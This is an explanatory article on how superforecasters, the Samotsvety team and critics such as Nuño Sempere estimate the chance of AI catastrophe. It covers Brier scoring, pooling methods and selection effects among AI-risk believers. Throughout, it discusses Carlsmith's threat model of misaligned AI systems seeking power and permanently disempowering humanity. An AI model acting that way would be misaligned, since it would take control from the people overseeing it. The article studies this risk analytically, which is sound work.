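# Skeptical assessments of AI doom by forecasters in and around effective altruism

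## Background: superforecasters, scoring and the argument for AI catastrophe

Between 2022 and 2024, skilled forecasters estimated how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Some belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good and that supplies much of the money and staff for work on AI risk. EA funders hired others. Many of these forecasters gave much lower probabilities than the people who work on AI risk.

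The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, according to Rose Hadshar and FRI in their post on the tournament's AI forecasts. The median AI expert gave 3%. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

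This is puzzling because there is reason to believe each group. The experts know more about AI, while the superforecasters have shown more skill at prediction, though on other subjects. How much that skill matters here depends on how people qualify as superforecasters and what kinds of questions they answer to do so.

### Who counts as a superforecaster

The term "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers online, and each year they named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them on teams together for the following year.

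Any ranking of thousands of people has a top 2%, so superforecasters might owe their status to luck. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected by chance. Across all the volunteers, one year's accuracy correlated with the next year's at 0.65. The project's own account, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, also reports that superforecasters were highly accurate two years in a row over hundreds of questions. Some of this persistence may be due to the teams, since superforecasters had better teammates from their second year on, but luck is unlikely to explain most of it.

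Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, now lets top performers on its public platform compete to become professional Superforecasters. Other forecasters who commented on AI risk, such as members of the Samotsvety team, became known through forecasting platforms.

A typical question in the original tournament asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most questions concerned geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away; *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) gives the range as a few weeks to several months. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, FRI is careful to credit superforecasters with accuracy "over short time horizons". A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers also chose questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

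The AI questions run to 2070 or 2100, and the answers are often below 1%, so the record covers neither that time span nor probabilities that low. Tetlock's earlier research on political experts found that accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. However, people who did well on one kind of tournament question tended to do well on the rest, across regions, formats and durations, and Kokotajlo takes the habits behind that success to be general truth-finding skills. That seems a fair reading, but all of those questions came from one tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a shorter summary of the same research, lists past performance in the same broad domain first among the factors associated with accuracy, and nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

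### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives higher chances of rain on the days when it rains than on the days when it stays dry.

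The tournament used a measure that takes in both abilities, the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the scorer writes 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the forecast, squares the difference and adds up the results. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Mellers and colleagues, in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), give the example of a forecaster who puts 75% on an outcome that then occurs:

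(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

If the outcome had not occurred, the score would have been 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. A forecaster who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. A simpler version of the score counts only one of the two outcomes, which halves every number. Someone who says 80% each time, and is right 80% of the time, averages 0.32, which Kokotajlo places near the middle of the tournament's field. The best superforecaster of the second year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14 on questions where random guessing would have scored 0.53.

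Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event, which the report doesn't affect. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

The same formula barely penalizes large relative errors about very unlikely events. Suppose something has a true probability of 4% and a forecaster says 0.4%, too low by a factor of ten. This worsens the forecaster's expected score by 2 × 0.036², or about 0.003, which is tiny compared with the gap of 0.39 between Lorch and random guessing. A forecaster could make this mistake habitually and still rank near the top. The superforecasters and the experts are roughly as far apart on AI extinction as 0.4% and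 4%, so a good Brier score is weak evidence about which group is right. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, FRI's research director, says that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low.

### The outside view and the inside view

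Tetlock advises forecasters to start with the outside view and then adjust cautiously using the inside view. Taking the outside view means ignoring the details of the case and asking how often things of this kind happen. For the South China Sea question, a forecaster would count the recent years in which such an incident killed someone. If it happened in six years out of ten, the forecaster would start at 60%. Taking the inside view means reasoning about the particular case, including which navies are on patrol, who has just made a threat and what each government stands to lose.

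Some evidence supports this order of work. When the project's trained forecasters labelled the principles behind their forecasts, only the use of comparison classes had a statistically significant association with greater accuracy. Kokotajlo cautions that questions with a good comparison class may simply be easier.

It is hard to choose a reference class for advanced AI. A forecaster who groups AI catastrophe with other predictions of the end of the world will start with a probability close to zero, because all of those have failed, while one who groups it with encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one will start much higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who puts little trust in the method for such cases, calls the resulting stalemate "reference class tennis". Much of the disagreement between skeptics and the worried is about which class to use and how far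 an inside-view argument should move someone from that starting probability.

### Pooling several estimates

Groups of forecasters usually publish one number, and the way they combine their answers can affect that number as much as the answers themselves. If three people give 0.1%, 5% and 50%, the ordinary average is 18.4%, mostly because of the 50% answer. The median, the middle answer when all are in order, is 5%. FRI reports medians for the XPT.

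A third method, popular among forecasters, is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability to odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, which here gives about 0.001, 0.053 and 1. The cube root of their product is 0.037, which converts back to a probability of 3.6%.

The methods differ most when someone gives an extreme answer. If the first person says 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the median stays at 5% and the average hardly moves, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.6% to 0.8%. Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on whether the extreme answer reflects knowledge or overconfidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average, and discusses two experts who give 10% and 1%. Their ordinary average is 5.5% and their geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The choice of method makes a modest difference in this example,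 but a much larger one when some answers are thousands of times smaller than others, as happens with forecasts of AI extinction.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Most of the forecasters were responding, directly or indirectly, to the argument that AI systems with the wrong objectives would have reason to seek power over humans, since power helps with nearly any objective, and that sufficiently capable systems might succeed. Joe Carlsmith, who was working on existential risk at the EA funder Open Philanthropy, set out this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he first made public in April 2021.

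The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand with reasonable accuracy how gaining or losing power over humans would affect those plans. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these probabilities gives the overall probability of catastrophe.

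| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's 2021 figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage in all | 65% | 13.5% |
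| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects a fully aligned system to be very hard to build, but he is much less sure that developers will struggle to build one that behaves well enough in practice, or that badly misaligned systems will still look safe to deploy after testing. On premise 5, he argues that a trillion dollars of damage is about what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause, far less than a loss of human control, and that governments and companies would probably react before humans lost control. He gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly in the similar hope that smaller failures will have served as warnings.

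He asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. Low-end and high-end figures for the premises gave totals of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regards the 5% as a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. A shorter version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) also comes to about 5%, but he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises, so this is a weak check. People have long disputed whether multiplying many tentative probabilities biases the answer downward.

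In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note has no new figures for the separate premises, but modest increases in three of them, to 55% for premise 3, 75% for premise 4 and 50% for premise 5, would double the total. Superforecasters later gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

Carlsmith also records two outside-view doubts. His picture strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are generally wrong. Also, the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who were drawn to the subject because it worries them. He tried to allow for both doubts in his figures, but the skeptical forecasters would give them much more weight.

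### Four outcomes, one nickname

People in these debates often quote a single number, their P(doom), for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term has no fixed definition or time frame, and it covers at least four outcomes without distinguishing them.

*Extinction* is the narrowest term. In the XPT it meant that AI kills everyone or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, while *catastrophe* meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and AI extinction at 0.38%, and the AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. Within each group, the choice of question therefore changes the estimate by a factor of four to six.

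The philosopher Toby Ord defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith, following him loosely, defines it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilization. A permanent tyranny would qualify even if it killed nobody. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% by 2120. That is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but as Hadshar and FRI point out, Ord's definition is broader and his date later.

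*AI takeover* is roughly Carlsmith's fifth premise, that misaligned systems permanently disempower humanity, whether by killing people or by largely peaceful means. He thinks takeover would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe, which is why he assigns this step 95%. AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without taking over, by giving the wrong humans too much power, but Carlsmith leaves such cases out of his total.

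Estimates of AI risk depend as much on the period they cover as on the outcomes they count. In a later FRI project, a group of skeptics put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the same group gave 30% when asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, which included AI halving the world's population. The group most worried about AI gave 40% to the same question.

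## Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts of AI takeover

In September 2022, eleven members of the forecasting team Samotsvety estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. That is about twelve times the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by the same year, though the two outcomes differ. It is also well above Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5% by 2070.

### The team and its record

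Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the team on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting platform later renamed INFER. They then invited people with strong records, mostly from the public forecasting platform Good Judgment Open and in a few cases from INFER or Metaculus. Lifland explained in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022) that they looked mainly for good scores and reasonable comments and did not apply ideological tests. However, some strong forecasters joined through social connections, which Lifland acknowledges tilted the group toward EA.

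According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, the three founders won the platform's 2020 season with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the second-best team. A relative score compares a team's Brier scores with those of other participants, so lower is better. The founders won again in 2021, with −3.259 against −0.889. An older version of the page, *Team achievements* (2022), gives the 2021 scores as −2.43 and −1.039. Those older figures fit the blogger Scott Alexander's description, quoted on Samotsvety's home page, of a team "around twice as good as the next-best team".

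Such ratios don't measure relative skill. A Brier score cannot exceed 2, so −3.259 must be a total over many questions, and a good team can improve its total by answering more of them. Individual scores on Good Judgment Open are easier to interpret. Samotsvety lists them for twelve members, all of whom had Brier scores 18% to 37% lower than the median. Sempere, for example, scored 0.206 where the median was 0.29. Some of this lead may be luck, since the team invited people who had already scored well, but the founders' two wins in a row are harder to attribute to luck. The team also reached fourth place on Insight Prediction, a betting site, but it did so through one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine, which is little evidence of skill.

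Samotsvety's members are good forecasters, and by 2023 four of the eleven who answered the AI survey were also superforecasters. But Samotsvety (2023) acknowledged that their record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. The record of superforecasters in general has the same limit.

The team had prepared for this subject more than most generalists do. Most members had read Carlsmith's report, although those short of time had skimmed it or watched a presentation instead. They discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five members had some expertise in AI. Lifland had researched how to make AI systems robust to adversarial inputs as an undergraduate, then worked at Ought, which applied AI to open-ended reasoning. Another member, Alex Lyzhov, was a doctoral student in machine learning.

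### What the eleven forecasters answered

The survey grew out of Lifland's review of *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3%, which Lifland thought was much too low. When a reader asked for the team's estimates, Lifland surveyed its members. He also included three questions that the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had separately asked the team to forecast.

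One question concerns transformative AI, usually understood as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and another concerns takeover by the APS systems described in Carlsmith's report. Both are conditional on no other catastrophe happening first. The foundation's three questions, which don't have this condition, concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labor would.

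| Question | All 11 forecasters | The 5 who were not highly engaged in EA before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no catastrophe precedes APS systems | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no catastrophe precedes it | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
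| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. That mean is sensitive to extreme answers, but dropping them made little difference here. The two extremes for takeover, 3% and 91.5%, largely cancel out, so keeping them would have raised the estimate only from 25% to about 27%. The estimate for catastrophe given AGI would have risen from 38% to about 42%.

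The disagreement within the team is much larger than any effect of the pooling method. The 25% figure is the middle of a group whose answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and the odds implied by the highest answer are about 350 times those implied by the lowest. When a reader of the post asked about these ranges, someone familiar with the individual answers replied that a narrow range would have been more worrying, since it might mean that the forecasters had anchored on one another. The same person added that some questions had one or two outliers at each end, with the other answers fairly close together.

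The 38% is conditional on AGI arriving and the 25% is not, so their ratio of about two-thirds is not takeover's share of the risk from AI. Dividing the 25% by the 81% chance of transformative AI gives a takeover risk of about 31% if such AI arrives, or roughly four-fifths of the 38%. The remainder would be other AI catastrophes, which the foundation's question also counted. This estimate is approximate because the questions use different dates and different definitions of advanced AI.

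Samotsvety published no reasons with the forecasts because the forecasters did not have time to write them up. Lifland had already explained his own estimate, 35% for takeover by 2100, in the review. Using that later deadline, he gave Carlsmith's six premises 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's 5% comes from two premises to which Carlsmith had given 40% each. Lifland gave 75% to the premise that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy, because controlling an agent much more capable than oneself seems very hard to him. He gave 80% to the premise that harmful power-seeking grows into permanent disempowerment, because he thought only a narrow range of systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to take over. He added that further reflection could move his total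 to anywhere between 10% and 90%.

### Separating out the effective altruists

Lifland calculated a separate aggregate for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in EA before they joined the team, to reduce any suspicion that the 25% reflected membership of a worried community more than forecasting. Most of the five had hardly engaged with EA, and one shared its outlook but was not involved in the community.

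These five gave 14% for takeover and 23% for existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070, a little over half the full group's figures. Their estimates of the chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2100 were slightly higher than the full group's. Dividing their 14% by their 86% chance of transformative AI gives a takeover risk of about 16% given such AI, compared with 31% for the whole team. The difference therefore seems to come from what they expected to happen after advanced AI arrives.

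That is what one would expect if involvement in EA raises people's estimates of AI risk, but five people are too few to establish that it does. If Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers here too, each figure rests on three people. If those three answers on takeover were 5%, 14% and 35%, for example, they would pool to 14%. If the person at 5% had said 15% instead, the result would have been 20%, closing about half of the gap with the full group.

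The five were also not independent of the rest of the team. The team's founders included committed effective altruists, most of the team had read the same report, and several of the five had become more involved in EA since joining. The separate aggregate is only weak evidence of whether a forecaster's earlier commitment to EA matters, because it covers so few people. It cannot show what equally skilled forecasters would have said if they had never met the team. It also cannot show whether commitment to EA raises estimates of AI risk, since people may join EA because they have thought about AI and found the risk high.

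### Lifland's ranking and the 2% on Metaculus

Before the survey, Lifland had expected the team to be very skeptical of Carlsmith's argument. When they discussed the report, almost all seemed to give at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. Lifland took this as some support for his own view, but cautioned against changing one's mind too much because of generalists' views when people with good judgment have spent years on the subject.

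He applied the same principle when he ranked the forecasts of AI risk to which he would defer:

1. Individuals with great judgment who have spent a great deal of time forecasting AI risk, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on when transformative AI might arrive.
2. The Samotsvety aggregates.
3. An aggregate of superforecasters.
4. AI experts with great judgment who have not spent much time forecasting AI risk. Lifland was least sure about this group, which he thought could belong anywhere from second to fourth.
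5. Everything else, including Metaculus and large surveys of AI researchers, to which he gave little weight.

Lifland admits to being biased about the second and third places. The ranking favors people who have spent more time on the subject, not simply those who are most worried, since Carlsmith is at the top and his estimate was lower than the team's. Much of the dispute between skeptics and the worried is about whether that time makes people more accurate or only more convinced. Lifland dismisses the surveys, arguing that most AI experts don't see it as their job to forecast what very powerful AI will do, and give incoherent answers when asked.

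A commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, pointed out that Metaculus's forecast was only 2% to 2.5%, compared with the team's 25%, and asked why the two groups of forecasters differed so much. The Metaculus figure came from its Ragnarök series, whose questions are about catastrophes that kill a large share of humanity, while a takeover need not kill most people. This difference may explain part of the roughly tenfold gap, but it would hardly account for all of it.

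Lifland's explanation is that Metaculus rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those forecasting AI there had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Sempere (2023) makes a similar complaint about the site's scoring rule in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, and adds that forecasting platforms pay little or nothing, so few people can afford to research questions in depth. This is a fair reason to distrust the 2%, but it does not explain why more work should raise the estimate. Carlsmith's own initial estimate was 5%, which is closer to Metaculus's than to Samotsvety's.

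Lifland's other reason is that Metaculus pools forecasts from anyone who opens an account, not a chosen group of strong performers. Another commenter supported this by noting that Lifland's own record on the site was about as good as the community aggregate, even though he had tried to answer as many questions as possible. But Metaculus also publishes a prediction that gives better forecasters more weight, and on yes-or-no questions it scored 0.438 at resolution, against 0.426 for the ordinary community forecast (higher is better). Because weighting by skill had barely improved accuracy on ordinary questions, a lack of skill is less likely to explain a tenfold difference on this one.

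Others in the thread mentioned a joke that forecasters on the site never lose points for wrongly predicting that the world will survive. This incentive problem applies to anyone forecasting extinction, including Samotsvety, but nobody in the thread could say how much it affected the 2%.

### The January 2023 update and the team's skeptics

On 21 January 2023, the team made new forecasts of when AGI would arrive, at the request of the research group Epoch. Eight members took part, nearly all of them from the earlier survey. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The year by which each member gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2034 to 2060, with an average of 2041. Four months earlier, the team had given AGI only a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years.

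The two sets of forecasts define AGI differently. In 2023, it meant a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try hard to unmask it and it must perform as well as a person who is more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The team noted that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become very valuable and capable, so the new definition is not obviously easier to meet. The forecasters attributed the change in their numbers to more time spent thinking, experience with the latest AI systems and new investment in them. They had also come to rely less on general formulas for how often long-awaited technologies arrive, and more on thinking through AI progress year by year, including the chance of a war over Taiwan. They gave no new estimate of takeover. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists the team's 31%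 for 2030 beside a figure of about 1% from superforecasters on a related question.

These forecasts don't fit the idea of Samotsvety as a skeptical bloc. The team's skeptics spoke only for themselves, as Sempere (2023) made plain in the title *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He was disputing estimates such as 80% by 2070, and he still considered the risk important. Anyone who cites him as representative of good forecasters has to explain why his teammates, with similar records, together arrived at 25%.

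Other forecasters with excellent records gave far lower probabilities than Samotsvety. Sempere described Samotsvety as "relatively bullish" on AI transforming the world and the forecasters chosen by FRI as more bearish, and gave reasons why short-term success might not settle who is right. People who forecast the next few months learn that things usually change more slowly than expected, a habit that may mislead them over decades. He also imagines a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. On average it takes 50 years for one to occur, and until then a forecaster who says 0% every year has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. By the Brier score, where lower is better, 49 years without a catastrophe add about 0.04 to the second forecaster's total and nothing to the first's. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the second forecaster finishes with about 1.96 and the first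 with 2, a difference of only 0.04.

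## Nuño Sempere's 2023 post and the argument from selection effects

Sempere published his post against very high estimates of AI risk on 23 January 2023, two days after Samotsvety's new AGI forecasts. Some of his doubts are about the case for worry, which he thinks relies on long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts. The rest are about how people come to hear and believe that case, and these matter to anyone who judges AI risk partly by what well-informed people think.

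### The post and its estimates

Sempere thinks that people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes at 70% to 80% or more are probably wrong. He had recently met someone at an EA social event who put it at 96% by 2070 and was poorly calibrated on a practice tool from Open Philanthropy. The anecdote illustrates the kind of confidence he had in mind, but it isn't evidence about other people with high estimates.

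Sempere himself gives about a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI will become possible and affordable to build by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. Carlsmith gave 65% to his first premise, which is roughly the same claim as Sempere's 40% estimate. Sempere gives no date or definition for doom. If his 10% also covers the period to 2070, and nearly all of it involves such systems, he puts the risk at about 25% once people can build them. Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply about 8%. On this reading, Sempere was less confident than Carlsmith that these systems would be feasible by 2070, but more pessimistic about what would happen if they were.

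He adds that the gap between his estimate and much higher ones makes little practical difference. His lower estimate makes him slightly more interested in other risks, and in measures such as bunkers that would help in many kinds of disaster.

Sempere lists several weaknesses in his post. He started from a feeling of unease and worries that he may have rationalized it by putting it into words. He is also reacting largely to views he absorbed between 2016 and 2019 from rationality camps, the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. He concedes that nobody may hold those views any more and says he is mostly arguing against his past self. So the post is better evidence of how one good forecaster came to distrust high estimates than of how strong the case for them was in 2023.

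Sempere also makes a smaller point, applicable to almost any forecast, that the probability a model gives differs from the probability a person should hold after allowing for the model being wrong. He has a weak impression that the most worried people don't make this adjustment. Suppose a model of AI risk gives 80%, and a forecaster has 60% confidence in the model and would say 10% without it. The forecaster's overall estimate should be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10%, or 52%. The same adjustment raises very low estimates, so if the model gave 0.1%, the overall estimate would be about 4%. Doubt about models is therefore a reason to avoid extreme estimates in both directions, but the result depends heavily on the fallback figure (here 10%), which doesn't come from any model.

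### Who stays to argue

The selection argument is that people who doubt the risk tend to leave the field, so those who stay are mostly people who found the case plausible to begin with. Sempere quotes from a casual discussion among Samotsvety members, one of whom points out that someone whose first reaction is to put the risk below one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years as a dissident in the field. The examples include neuroscientists who doubt that larger neural networks will produce the relevant abilities, engineers who find progress in machine learning slow, and policy specialists who expect AI to be basically safe by default.

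In Sempere's view, the people who stay form a small, intelligent community that has spent a great deal of time on arguments for worrying about AGI, and no community has put the same effort into arguments against. A departing skeptic who is asked to justify their doubts on the spot will probably give a weak answer, and the community will have a good rebuttal. The same skeptic might do much better after working on the objection for years. Sempere suspects that selection also affects which evidence comes to light.

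Funding adds to the imbalance. MIRI employs people to write about the danger, and Sempere remarked in the comments that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" pays anyone to write that MIRI is wrong.

Newcomers also meet the community one at a time. Sempere has heard very worried people say that each newcomer has different reasons for rejecting the case, and that they can persuade every one, but only through individual conversation. This troubles him because a newcomer brings a few objections to people who have spent years collecting answers, and so tends to lose the argument, even if all the newcomers' objections together would outweigh the case for worry. One commenter illustrated this with invented numbers, in which the skeptic arrives with 20 pieces of evidence, the community responds with 50, and nobody finds out that the skeptical side could have had 100.

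The Samotsvety discussion compares this situation with religious apologetics. Christian apologists, Marxists and libertarians probably all feel that they win the argument on its merits, since they have answers to every common objection and their opponents have never heard those answers. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so even a fair-minded investigator would find more and better-developed material in its favor. Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence are another example, because they are hard to follow and it takes some work to see why they fail.

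The team member who makes the comparison adds that selection does not make a view false. Defenders of evolution built up a similar stock of replies to creationists, and they were right. Many scientific theories also began with a few committed supporters. But selection does undermine the claim that anyone who looks at the merits will see which side is right. The team member suggests better evidence, such as whether people move toward one side as they learn more, or whether one side's supporters generally reason better.

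Other members of the team argued against this, but Sempere mentions their counterpoints without saying what they were. His readers therefore see only part of the discussion. That is a small fault in an informal post, but it shows how easily the selection he describes can happen without any intent to mislead.

### How filtering produces agreement

The economist Philip Trammell described the process more exactly in a post that Sempere recommends and that *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and each person's impression is the arguments' true strength plus a random error. The unimpressed leave, and the rest raise their remaining objections and hear a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening believe the claim.

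Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people hear the first of four rounds. Each round persuades 60% of those who hear it, and the rest leave.

| Round | People who hear it | People it persuades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 |

Of the 216 people who heard the whole case, 60% believe it. If all 1,000 had heard every round, with the same chance of rejecting each one, only 13% would have believed it. A true claim should persuade a larger share of people in each round than a false one, but someone who talks only to the people left at the end cannot see those rates.

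Trammell adds that when a claim rests on a long, loose inference, skeptics drop out at different steps, and most people accept any particular step. Believers therefore find that almost everyone who knows the reply to a given skeptic's objection thinks the objection fails. In the example, the 400 people who left after the first round all objected to something that the 130 believers accept. This fits what Sempere heard about newcomers and their individual reasons, but one would also expect it if the claim were true and the skeptics were making various mistakes.

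When Noosphere89 posted the passage on LessWrong, a user named Raemon replied from experience. He had once hesitated to accept the case for AI risk because it was complicated, and he could imagine clever people talking him into it even if it were false. Over about four years he read what the critics wrote, and many of them seemed not to understand the main points. He has since seen better critics, but none has persuaded him that AI is not extremely risky. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim but thought that strong selection still limits how much anyone can learn from arguments. I think both are right. Trammell's model also predicts poor critics, because the people with the best objections may have left before writing them down.

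Another writer, 1a3orn, added that a movement whose early arguments are bad may face fewer refutations later. He compared this to advance-fee scams, in which an implausible story puts off everyone except the people likely to pay. He did not accuse anyone of planning it, since belief systems that happen to repel critics early will tend to survive anyway.

### Ten arguments and twenty people

Selection affects how much weight to give a large number of arguments. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears ten arguments that each multiply the odds by 1.5. If the arguments are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the probability reaches about 86%. If the ten are versions of only two arguments, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, and the probability reaches 20%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate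 how much someone can overestimate the risk by counting overlapping arguments as independent.

Missing counterarguments can distort an estimate as much. Suppose ten independent counterarguments exist, each dividing the odds by 1.5, but people have worked out only three of them. Someone who fairly weighs all the known arguments on both sides will arrive at about 65%. Including the other seven would bring the estimate back to 10%.

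One real list of this kind is AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which begins with the argument that people will build highly capable agents whose goals conflict with human welfare. It also gives selected counterarguments, so at least some people concerned with AI risk collect objections too. In *Against doom and pause AI*, the skeptical blogger segyges credits 1a3orn with a good case that having many arguments is not a merit in itself. Segyges therefore tries to include only arguments against doom that overlap little.

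A similar problem arises in counting people. Suppose that *n* people make equally accurate estimates and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For twenty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, this gives 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2. Even a thousand such people would count for less than 1.25. If the correlation were 0.2, the twenty would count for about four. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who work on AI risk, but it is probably well above zero, because many of them read the same authors and know one another. One commenter was surprised by how many people in AI safety had first been involved in EA or LessWrong.

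The formula depends on how correlated people's errors are, but outsiders can see only their answers. Astronomers agree on the distance to the Moon because they have measured it well, and their remaining errors may be nearly independent. Agreement about AI risk could likewise come partly from good evidence. The formula also applies to skeptics, who may share training, friends and habits of thought. It does not show whether a group's estimate is too high or too low, so correlated errors are a reason for more uncertainty, while only the filtering that Trammell describes is a reason to expect an error in a particular direction.

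### The Bay Area and the workshops

Sempere observes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI risk community lives, often come to think the risk is higher. He takes this as a sign of social pressure. He suspects that leaders there treat short timelines and high risk as the rational view, so newcomers have an incentive to be persuaded and to come up with arguments for it. Taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to adopt unusual beliefs, whether or not they are true.

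Sempere bases some of this on his own experience at ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organized until 2019. CFAR also ran workshops on clearer thinking. He quotes a CFAR cofounder, who had since left, as writing that these workshops had a usually hidden aim of making participants afraid of AI risk and perhaps recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. Sempere gives less weight to arguments from some of the people involved because of this, but he calls this a personal adjustment that may not apply to others. He also reports an ESPR instructor's statement that the camp has separated from CFAR and tried to fix such problems.

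This is the weakest part of the post as evidence about AI. A former insider's account and one participant's memories may show that some people used bad methods of persuasion, but bad methods can also spread a true belief. The observation about the Bay Area could also be explained by people already growing more worried before they moved there, or by their meeting people there who know more about AI. To separate these effects, someone would have to record people's estimates before they moved and compare them with the estimates of similar people who studied the same arguments elsewhere.

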